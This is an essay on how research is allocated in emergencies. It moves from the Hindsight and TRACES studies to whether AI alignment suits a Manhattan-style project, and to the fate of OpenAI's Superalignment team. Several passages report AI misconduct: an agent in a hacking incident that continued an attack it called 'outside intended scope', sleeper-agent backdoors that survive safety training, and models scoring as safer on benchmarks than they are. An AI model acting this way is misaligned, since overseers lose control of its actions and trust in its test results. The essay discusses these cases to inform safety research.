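Suppose that a new method is better than the old one, but each laboratory's test has a 20 per cent chance of suggesting otherwise. If three laboratories pool their tests and follow the majority, they will all drop the method 10.4 per cent of the time. If they keep their results to themselves, all three will drop it only 0.8 per cent of the time, and any laboratory that continues with it can win the others back later. In the next period, though, each laboratory is more likely to be using the better method if they pool their results (about 90 per cent, against 80). Sharing everything is therefore better when one period is left, but when many are left it may be better to let a stubborn laboratory continue without seeing its colleagues' discouraging results.

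Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model in 2017 with a wider range of assumptions. They found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, because there are few researchers, the experiments are small or the methods differ very little. The calculation shows the same pattern. With nine laboratories pooling their results instead of three, the chance that they all drop the better method falls to about 2 per cent. With three laboratories whose tests each mislead only 2 per cent of the time, it is about 0.1 per cent. Zollman's result is therefore a poor justification for wartime secrecy. A better protection is to keep funding an unpopular method while everyone reads the results, as Oppenheimer did with implosion.

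### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much undirected research had contributed to useful things, and got wildly different answers.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined whether the Department of Defense's research money was well spent. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They compared each with its predecessor to find science or technology that the older system did not use. They then traced each idea back to the person who had it first by asking each user where it had come from. They counted "events", each running from the conception of an idea to the first demonstration that it was feasible.

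The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article in *Science*, gave an early account of the findings. Nearly 95 per cent of events had started from a recognised defence need, and 0.3 per cent, which would be about two events, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much undirected research, commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES, short for Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science, appeared in 1968. It looked at five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memories) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen solid. It traced their origins as far back as the 1850s, and began the history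 of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than fifty years before their first commercial use in computers. It classed about 70 per cent of the key events as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 military systems, mostly improved versions of older ones | 5 new civilian products or techniques |
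| How far back | About 1945 for technology, 1935 for science | As far as the 1850s |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The obvious explanation is how far back Hindsight looked. It deliberately left out the work of Newton and Maxwell and most of quantum mechanics, because the older weapons it used for comparison had depended on them too. Sherwin and his co-author wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought it entered technology mainly as settled theory, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. Asking engineers where an idea came from will not detect that contribution.

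TRACES's own figures suggest that this explains only part of the gap. By 20 years before each innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. With a 20-year window, TRACES would have kept about 21 of the 70 undirected events in every 100, and about 19 of the other 30 if those all followed the timing of mission-oriented research. The undirected share would fall from 70 per cent to a little over half, still far above 0.3 per cent.

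So the rest of the gap must come from other differences. A better torpedo probably depended less on recent science than the first video recorder did. The two studies, each of which reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor, also classified research differently. Hindsight called research undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, while each TRACES team made its own judgements without detailed common rules.

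Neither count measures how important an event was. Hindsight gave the transistor the same weight as a welding technique, on the grounds that a missile's computer needs all its parts. Both studies also began with successes and worked backwards, so neither shows how much research of either kind led nowhere. We therefore can't tell from these studies which kind returned more per dollar.

For someone with a deadline, though, Hindsight and TRACES agree more than their headline findings suggest. Hindsight found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and that some undirected work took 20 or more. In TRACES, only about 15 per cent of the undirected events happened in the last ten years before the innovation, and these late events made up about a tenth of all the key events. Undirected research that starts now will probably contribute little within five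 years, but a tenth is too large a share to ignore.

Hindsight's less famous findings are more relevant to who should choose what to research. Several programmes, including the Navy's mine and torpedo research and the Air Force's Navaho missile, repeatedly turned out to be the source of knowledge used in other weapons. All had central management and specific goals, but left researchers free to try several approaches. Central managers were therefore funding exploration, mostly without a deadline, since only Navaho was meant to deliver a particular system by a given time.

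The study also looked at some important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case the experts disagreed sharply about the approach, and the person who turned out to be right left the group and found money elsewhere. The report concluded that every field should have more than one source of funds. That is an argument against a single central body, but several directed agencies would meet that recommendation as well as a system of free researchers would.

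### Freedom early, direction late

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) uses an economic model to compare universities, where scientists choose their own approach, with firms, where a manager chooses for them. The model provides a reason to switch between these arrangements as a project advances.

A project has a fixed number of stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage there is a practical approach, which may complete the stage, and an alternative, which does nothing for the project but which scientists may find more interesting. Scientists prefer the practical approach with probability α. They lose *z* when they work on the approach they like less, so a firm must pay them (1 − α)*z* more than a university does.

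Direction therefore costs an extra (1 − α)*z* per scientist, and raises the chance that the scientist does the practical work from α to 1. If one scientist doing that work completes the stage with probability *p*, and completing it is worth Π, the gain is (1 − α)*p*Π. Direction is worthwhile when *p*Π is greater than *z*. Early on, Π is small because many later stages could still fail. It grows with each success, so a project should begin with free scientists and later move to directed ones.

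The paper's worked example has eight stages and a final prize of 100. Each scientist doing the practical work has a 10 per cent chance of completing a stage, α is one half and *z* is 1. Free scientists cost nothing and directed ones cost 0.5 each. The table shows what the project is worth at the start of a stage under each arrangement, assuming the project uses the better arrangement afterwards.

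| Stage | Free scientists | Directed scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 31.3 | 45.6 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 80.8 |

The best plan is three free stages followed by five directed ones, which gives the project a 7.8 per cent chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 per cent. At the wages it pays, the firm can justify hiring only about two people for the second stage, and they have a 20 per cent chance of completing it. A much larger group of free scientists, working for lower wages, would have had a 50 per cent chance.

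The argument depends on scientists accepting lower pay in exchange for freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found pay differences of roughly 20 to 30 per cent. They think the true cost of direction is higher, since some scientists would refuse a directed job at any wage.

The model contains no deadline, so it cannot show directly what happens when time is short, but a crisis can change other quantities in it. War made the prize larger and probably made scientists mind less about giving up their freedom. Either change makes it best to direct research from an earlier stage. If the prize in the example is 200 instead of 100, direction is best from the first stage.

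A deadline also weakens one reason for giving scientists freedom. In an extended version of the model, scientists who stray from a project sometimes start new lines of research. A firm would shut these down because they are too far from making money, so universities should keep a project for longer. But new lines that could not finish before the deadline are worth nothing to someone who cares only about results by that date, so in this case a short horizon counts against both exploring and letting scientists choose.

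All of this assumes that a manager can tell the practical approach from the alternative. That was reasonable for the engineers building plutonium plants in 1943, but not in 1939, before Frisch and Peierls had done their calculation. A manager who kept physicists to what looked practical then would have had them working on the wrong thing. The paper relaxes the assumption a little by making managers spend effort to find out which approach is better, and leaving scientists free when the managers fail. If nobody can find out, the manager has no useful orders to give, even when the prize is very large.

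### Living off earlier research

Vannevar Bush argued that directed research made its wartime advances only because of "a large backlog of scientific data accumulated through basic research", in a passage quoted by The New Atlantis. In his 1945 report, he used the same idea to argue for public funding, comparing basic research to capital that practical applications draw on.

Conant's description of the war effort fits this. In a 1947 passage quoted by Gross and Sampat, he wrote that the basic problem had been to organise quick links between research and production, and between both and the troops at the front. On this description, the job was mainly to get results into use, which assumes that the results existed or soon would.

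The computer is a good example of how old the research behind wartime projects could be. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, with no machine in mind. In 1937 Claude Shannon, a student looking after Vannevar Bush's mechanical calculating machine at MIT, showed that the same algebra described electrical switches. Britain's Colossus and the American ENIAC followed in the 1940s.

Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University has called Bush's claim that curiosity pays off in technology a "bald-faced but beautiful lie", and wants research steered towards practical problems. Examples like Boole's cannot settle the dispute because, like TRACES, they work backwards from a successful technology and so leave out the logicians whose work nobody has used. Shannon also made the connection between Boole's logic and circuits while working on a practical machine.

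Even so, the narrower claim about the war holds up well. Randall and Boot sized their magnetron with a formula from 1902, and the physics of radio echoes was ready before anyone wanted to use it to find bombers. If a stock of earlier research exists, it is sensible in an emergency to stop adding to it and have everyone work on using it, because the loss comes later. The Polaris A-1, the first American ballistic missile launched from a submarine, was developed on a very tight schedule and entered service in 1960. Hindsight found that it contained surprisingly little new technology, and that a later version, the A-3, used much more.

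But people under pressure tend to overestimate how much is already known. Officials approved the Lance missile and two other systems in Hindsight's sample after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41 per cent of the new ideas that went into Lance, and 60 per cent of those in Minuteman II, came after development had begun. The report blamed engineers for extrapolating too hopefully from what they had built before. Systems that went through a stage of trial designs first, such as the Navy's mines, typically had about a third as many unsolved problems when full development started.

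## Whether AI alignment has a defined target

A central body that directs research has to know what would count as progress. Most people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety assume this is clear, and most of their critics deny it.

### What the calls ask for

In the 2023 Salon article *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety*, a sociologist who studies technological change proposed that governments fund an international "San Francisco Project". It would be more ambitious than the Manhattan Project and bring leading scientists together to "solve the technical problem of building safe AI". It could take the form of a single facility cut off from outside networks, large grants for university laboratories, or cash prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for "an end-to-end solution to the alignment problem".

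These versions would centralise different things. In a single facility, somebody would probably assign the problems, whereas a prize lets competitors choose their own problems and methods. In every version the centre sets the goal, and a prize also needs a judge who can tell whether someone has won. The Air Ministry offered £1,000 for a death ray that could kill a sheep at 100 yards. The Salon article gives no comparable test for alignment.

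The idea is still popular. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) expands on his call at a policy summit in Ottawa in November for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He wants the response to go beyond research, and links it to efforts to slow the release of unsafe models, which would allow time for safer designs and regulation.

In Washington, a "Manhattan Project" for AI usually means a programme to build advanced AI first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called that race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The original Manhattan Project is a closer model for that programme than for an alignment project, which might have to slow the race down.

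### Five assumptions

Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, examine the common suggestion that we should "solve the alignment problem" in case autonomous AI systems take control of human affairs. They say that people who discuss it often assume that alignment is binary, a natural kind, mainly a technical problem, realistically achievable or clearly operationalisable. All five were roughly true of the atomic bomb by 1942, but Friederich and Dung argue that each may be false of alignment.

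The bomb came close to being a binary problem, one that is either solved or not. A badly designed bomb might explode weakly, as the plutonium gun would have, but below the critical mass there is no explosion at all. Present AI systems are different because they mostly behave well but sometimes do not. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system takes ten million actions a day and does something its developers clearly did not want once in every million. It would misbehave ten times a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on what it does. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

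Alignment work can make partial progress even if the failure some researchers fear is binary, with AI systems either taking control or not, because several imperfect precautions could each make a takeover less likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute seems to see the failure as binary, and wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this line as an example of treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all.

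A natural kind is a category that exists in nature however people classify things. Uranium-235 is one, so physicists who studied it separately in Birmingham and Chicago could be sure they were studying the same thing. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find at least three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others ask whether its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society. The researchers most worried about an AI takeover ask whether the system is working towards outcomes that people do not want.

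These aims can conflict. Making a chatbot less likely to invent facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But someone worried about an AI takeover may not want this change without other safeguards, because a more competent system may also be better at evading its overseers. A director told to make progress on alignment would have to decide whose version of alignment to pursue. Nixon's cancer programme had a similar difficulty, because it set out to conquer about 200 diseases grouped under one name.

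Building the bomb was mainly a technical problem, and people could tell whether it worked without deciding whether to drop it. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that facts and values are harder to separate in alignment. For example, researchers often test whether a training method makes a chatbot more helpful by asking people to rate its answers. Someone who thinks people underrate long, careful answers because they take effort to read would draw a different conclusion from the same experiment.

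Researchers can reply that they only study how to make a system follow a goal, and that choosing the goal is someone else's job. Dung thinks they seldom present their results that way. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also warns that too narrow a focus on aligning AI with human values may create a "false promise" of a technological solution. The reply is still somewhat convincing where the developers' intentions are clear. It leaves the question of whose goals an AI system should follow to politics, as happened with the question of who should control the bomb.

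Alignment is much less certain to be achievable than an atomic bomb was in 1942. Großmann cites proofs about how hard it is to check that a system behaves as intended on every possible input. For simple neural networks, this is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a practical time for every large network. For designs that can run any computer program, it is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer.

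Großmann points out that these are worst-case results. No method can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers routinely prove that particular programs will. These results make it unlikely that anyone will find a general way to certify whatever system a company has trained. They give much less reason to doubt that someone could design a system that is easy to check.

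In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 57 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed rated alignment harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54 per cent thought it was at least a very important problem. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

An operationalisable goal is one that researchers can turn into a test, which is most of what a defined target requires. Großmann objects that people who judge alignment by its consequences can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If transformers later did great damage, it would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences.

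He wants people to set the standard beforehand, as in negligence law, where courts consider what someone could have known at the time. But a standard set in advance can go out of date, and AI may contribute to this, because people who use AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act on their own. Bomb research did not have this problem, since the bomb did not change what counted as an explosion.

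Friederich and Dung's larger worry is that this framing may bias societies towards developing and releasing AI faster than is responsible. If people expect a big enough project to solve alignment, continuing to build more powerful systems in the meantime may seem reasonable. The Salon article gives some support to this worry. Its author found the idea of slowing AI research compelling but politically infeasible, and suggested funding safety research on a huge scale instead.

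The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also treats alignment as a problem with a solution, but concludes that AI development should stop until somebody finds it. The officials Gibbons quotes want to win a race, so a more accurate description of alignment might not slow them down much.

### Failures that researchers can already measure

The critics' case is weaker against a project that tackles only part of alignment. Radar engineers could compare the ranges of two sets without knowing how to measure the success of air defence as a whole. Alignment researchers may likewise be able to define parts of their problem.

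According to Großmann, recent definitions by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if it does no harm. METR used the term "misalignment incident" for a recent hacking case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the AI agents that took part noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", that its peers were doing it anyway and that they should continue. People who disagree about most things in AI safety can agree that such behaviour is a failure and can count how often it happens.

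Dung describes experiments with fairly clear tests. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, then gave them the usual safety training. In some cases the trigger still worked. Anyone who thinks they have a better training method can try it on similar models. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on feedback from GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Under some conditions GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2.

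Dung concludes that at least some strands of this work are unified enough for philosophers to study as a science. Researchers test a distinctive set of techniques, make general causal claims, and build on each other's results. He leaves open whether the field as a whole has a single subject.

Directed allocation could work well for problems like these. A central body could publish a list of failures, pay for several methods against each one, and drop the methods that did badly. But Jha and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish such measurable stand-ins, which they call "alignment proxies", from the ideal they stand for. The American cancer programme also used a measurable stand-in, three mouse tumours that were a poor guide to most human cancers. Hubinger and colleagues knew the trigger in their experiment because they had put it there, but nobody would know what to look for in a system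 that had become deceptive by itself.

The proxies can also get worse as people use them. In one study cited by Großmann, models trained on texts describing how safety evaluations work refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model can look safer in a test than it is. In another, training a system increasingly hard to score well on a proxy at first improved its real performance and then reduced it. The mouse tumours that misled cancer researchers did not change in response to being used as a test.

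### Definitions on the model of cryptography

Some researchers think precise definitions of safety are missing because too few people have tried to write them. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wants to produce such definitions for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its founders are Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it, and the cryptographers Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser won a Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs.

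Their model is cryptography. Designers once made up codes, waited for somebody to break them, and patched them. In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for a code to be secure. Under this definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one, picked at random. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess which message it was noticeably more than half the time. The definition covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and it gives designers something to prove.

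RESI points out that these inventions have withstood decades of attack. That claim may now need qualifying. Scott quotes a Guardian article of 28 November 2026, which reported that leading computer scientists thought AI companies might have made a discovery about cryptography. Such a discovery might give hackers a way to read information held by banks and governments. Even so, cryptographers are in a better position than alignment researchers would be. Their security proofs rest on stated assumptions, usually that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. If an assumption turns out to be false, cryptographers can work out which systems depended on it and move to other systems, and they still agree on what "secure" means.

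It is much less clear whether alignment has a definition like this. The cryptographic definition works partly because it has a simple aim, which is that the attacker should learn nothing about the message. A precise definition can also leave out what people were worried about. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) defined a "strategic" alignment problem and proved that most machine-learning algorithms then in use did not have it. That result would reassure only readers who agreed that the definition covered the danger.

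Proofs about how AI behaves in the real world also need a model of that world. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, suggested combining scientific world-models with mathematical proofs, and a British research agency then took up the idea. Großmann gives an example of how such a model can fall short. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This looks harmless until a new germ appears that relies on almost the same interaction, which makes the work potentially dangerous. An earlier safety proof could have been correct, but its model would not have included the germ.

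RESI expects some definitions to fail, and says that an impossibility result may show that researchers need to reformulate a problem. It is less convincing on whether its approach is fast enough. Its answer begins "It has to be", and adds that fields like cryptography have moved quickly once the right people worked on the right questions, and that partial results can help with present systems.

### Is the field pre-paradigmatic?

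Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, but Dung partly disagrees. Kuhn used "paradigm" both for everything a field's members share, including their techniques and values, and for a single achievement that others copy. Alignment research has something of each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant method for language models, people rank a model's answers and the rankings guide its further training. Many later methods are variations on it. Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, sets topics and readings for a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania much as he might in an established subject.

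Some researchers say that the label "pre-paradigmatic" describes a community more than a subject. They see it used mainly on a few online forums and by the funders connected with them, while other people working on alignment use the ordinary methods of machine learning. They add that funding pre-paradigmatic research gives grantees a reason never to settle on a paradigm.

Others answer that alignment is unlike most sciences, where experiments eventually settle which of the rival approaches is right. Nobody can experiment on an AI system that does not exist yet, and people may have to get alignment right on the first attempt. Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from weaker systems. Views range from the belief that methods that work on today's models will work on later ones, which would make alignment an ordinary science, to the belief that success on today's models is no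 evidence at all about later ones.

This disagreement matters more than the label for the choice between directed and autonomous allocation. Alignment researchers share many methods and some problems, but they have no shared standard of success for systems more capable than people. A central body would need one to decide which work to stop. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planners included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, shows that people from many institutions can agree on a list of topics, but one of the topics to be researched is "Defining the system's purpose". Jha and colleagues want separate conferences for different ideals of alignment, which would make sense if alignment is several fields.

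### 1939 or 1942?

Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagined a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of leading AI scientists, launched when human-level AI seemed only months or a few years away. For the project to work, he wrote, there would already have to be a limited set of concepts, theories and tools that gave a broad route to an aligned system, and agreement among the managers and scientists about the danger and how soon it would arrive. He did not say that such a project was likely or desirable.

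In 2022 he thought that neither existed. He argued that even very large sums would not be enough without a common understanding of the problem. He also doubted that 40 well-paid, highly motivated scientists could solve it in a few years, partly because conceptual work is hard to divide up. He therefore wanted researchers to clarify the case for the danger and narrow the possible routes until a large effort could take one over.

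A reader replied that bomb theory was considerably more advanced when the Manhattan Project began than alignment theory was in 2022, and van Merwijk agreed. In the reader's simplified account, the physicists lacked only two numbers, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which a plant could separate it. If a bomb took 50 kilograms and a plant made 100 grams a day, they would need 500 days, and if it took 5 kilograms, they would need 50. The real problem was harder, because the rate depended on machines that shorted out and barriers nobody could yet make, and Los Alamos could not have predicted the problem with the plutonium gun from either number. But in 1942 physicists could at least state much of their uncertainty in kilograms and days.

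The common understanding that van Merwijk wanted has come closer since then. Goldwasser now works on AI safety, and so does Jacob Tsimerman, who in July 2026 won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The concepts and the route are still missing, at least for very capable systems. "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," Tsimerman says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He has co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will start its first full research semester in January 2027 and, according to Hemmadi (2026), aims to find ways to quantify the risks of AI. As a co-founder, Tsimerman has a reason to stress that ideas are missing, but he also says he would be "thrilled to be scooped".

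In this respect alignment in 2026 looks more like fission in 1939, when some able people were already alarmed but most of them were thinking of a bomb made from tons of natural uranium. Dickens (2026) complains in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that AI capabilities receive about 100 times as much investment as alignment, and that the safety effort lacks the rigour of the Apollo programme. More money might well help, but in 1939 a large budget would probably have gone mostly into the wrong kind of bomb, because Frisch and Peierls had not yet asked what fast neutrons would do in pure uranium-235.

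Alignment is in one way further back than atomic bomb research was in 1939. Physicists then did not know whether a bomb was possible, but they would all have recognised one, whereas alignment researchers do not yet agree on what they would need to see to call a system aligned. For the measurable failures of present models, though, 1942 is a fair comparison, because researchers have known targets, several methods to try and a way to tell which is working.

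The rest of the field would look more like bomb research in 1942 if measurements on present systems could predict the behaviour of more capable ones. Frisch and Peierls made a similar connection between how easily neutrons hit uranium nuclei, which physicists could measure in a laboratory, and the behaviour of a bomb, which nobody could test on a small scale. Alignment researchers could look for such a connection by writing down predictions. Suppose a group measures how often three generations of a model deceive their testers, then correctly predicts the rate for the fourth before anyone has trained it. If it could do this repeatedly, even after the training methods had changed, that would be good evidence that the field resembles bomb research in 1942. It would also help if rival groups agreed on a test in advance and the losers then dropped their method.

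If the predictions failed whenever models became much more capable, that would be evidence that alignment is at the stage nuclear research had reached in 1939. So would a series of projects that each passed a test everyone else considered irrelevant. Successful predictions would be weaker evidence than a measurement on uranium, because they could suddenly start to fail if models learned to recognise the tests.

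Alignment may also have no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls calculation because there is no single quantity to calculate. The three ideals that Jha and colleagues describe suggest this. If so, cancer research in 1971 would be a better comparison than fission research at any date. Researchers would make progress on one failure at a time, as doctors did with individual cancers such as childhood leukaemia, and a project that promised to solve alignment as a whole would repeat Mary Lasker's mistake of treating cancer as a single problem.

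## Alignment programmes that set goals and dates

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

### The Superalignment plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave its reasons for a four-year programme that would run to July 2027. It thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Existing training methods depended on people judging an AI system's answers, and people could not reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves.

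The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with vast amounts of computing power and have it work on aligning more capable systems. It did not plan to align a superintelligence directly. Leike thought that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem.

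The automated researcher would have to be aligned too. To train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and would study how a model behaves on tasks that its supervisors cannot oversee. The team would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected them.

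OpenAI said in a footnote that success would mean producing evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. This leaves the decision to people who mean different things by alignment. The automated researcher was a clearer target, though someone would still have to judge the quality of its alignment research.

The company also invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, because it considered the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem". If that was right, newcomers would face a small pivot penalty, like the physicists who joined the Radiation Laboratory. Their experience would help less if alignment also needed new concepts.

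The best-known result came in December 2023, when Burns and colleagues published the experiment in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 closed. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on the weak model's answers, errors included, it has closed two-thirds of the gap. On language tasks, a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5.

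This is a defined target for one part of the problem, since anyone can try to recover more of the gap. But the test may make the method look better than it is. GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, so weak supervision only had to bring out abilities it already had. A system with abilities no human has would not have had such text to learn them from.

### Why the team ended

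By most accounts the team never got the computing power it was promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work, who said that OpenAI gave the team far less than 20% and repeatedly refused its requests for more. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike said much the same in public.

The pledge was also vague. It covered 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, "over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count this. It could mean 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, the company could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. Even 20 per cent in each year would have become a smaller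 share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If its computing power had doubled every year (a made-up rate), 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

Sutskever sat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He did not return to work after Altman got his job back, and he formally left in May 2024. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more computing power. Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

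Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they would put more weight on testing the models the company was developing than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. That view is defensible, since researchers can measure failures only in present models. But OpenAI adopted it less than a year into a four-year programme, after two resignations, and nobody presented it as a judgement that the team's research had failed.

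OpenAI's commitment to its Superalignment team failed first, and the team lost resources as a result. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman, but one said it had plagued the team from the start, which suggests that office politics was not the only cause. OpenAI needed the same chips for its products and reset its computing budget every quarter, so Leike had to keep asking for computing power the company had already promised him. Groves could borrow 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury, and Warp Speed's product leaders could release money themselves. The Superalignment team also had a goal and a date, but it did not have that kind of control over the resources it needed.

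The target never got a proper test, because the team ended with more than three years left. The target may still have done some harm. A team that can show how many kilograms of uranium it has separated can argue for more equipment, but a team whose success means convincing other researchers some years later has a harder time getting chips that could go to a product that earns money.

### What replaced it

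OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that the company had made safety report to a research leader. Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the newspaper and the company agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks.

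OpenAI kept the goal of building an automated researcher. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's target date. It said it had already built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

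In 2023 OpenAI's automated researcher was meant for alignment, which is now one of several intended uses. OpenAI writes that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and admits that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. The new goal does not specify how much of the system's time will go to alignment.

An episode in August 2026 shows how quickly unreserved computing power can move to other work. OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models on security grounds, and the computing power going to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of that drop went to other models, so the total for that kind of training hardly changed.

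### Public and philanthropic money

Outside the companies, funders mostly influence alignment research by choosing whom to pay. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round went to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute could also provide computing power and regular advice from its own researchers.

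The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the project's two goals as stopping AI systems from endangering collective security, even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. The institute lists problems by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, but also accepts proposals on problems it has not listed. It warns that the longer entries mostly cover areas its own staff and collaborators happen to know, which are not necessarily the most important.

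The UK AI Security Institute had expected to reopen applications for its Alignment Project in summer 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who expect advanced AI soon would consider losing a year a major setback.

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed more in August alone than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and was more than four times the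 Alignment Project's entire first round.

Short timelines are one of the funder's main reasons for hurrying, and it has changed its procedures to match. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The funder approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematical institute 12 days after the first conversation. In the 1970s the National Cancer Institute needed at least nine months to fund a new lead by grant. A planner this fast keeps much of the advantage that Bolton and Farrell's planner gets from acting at once. But fewer people check each decision, so mistaken grants can go out just as quickly.

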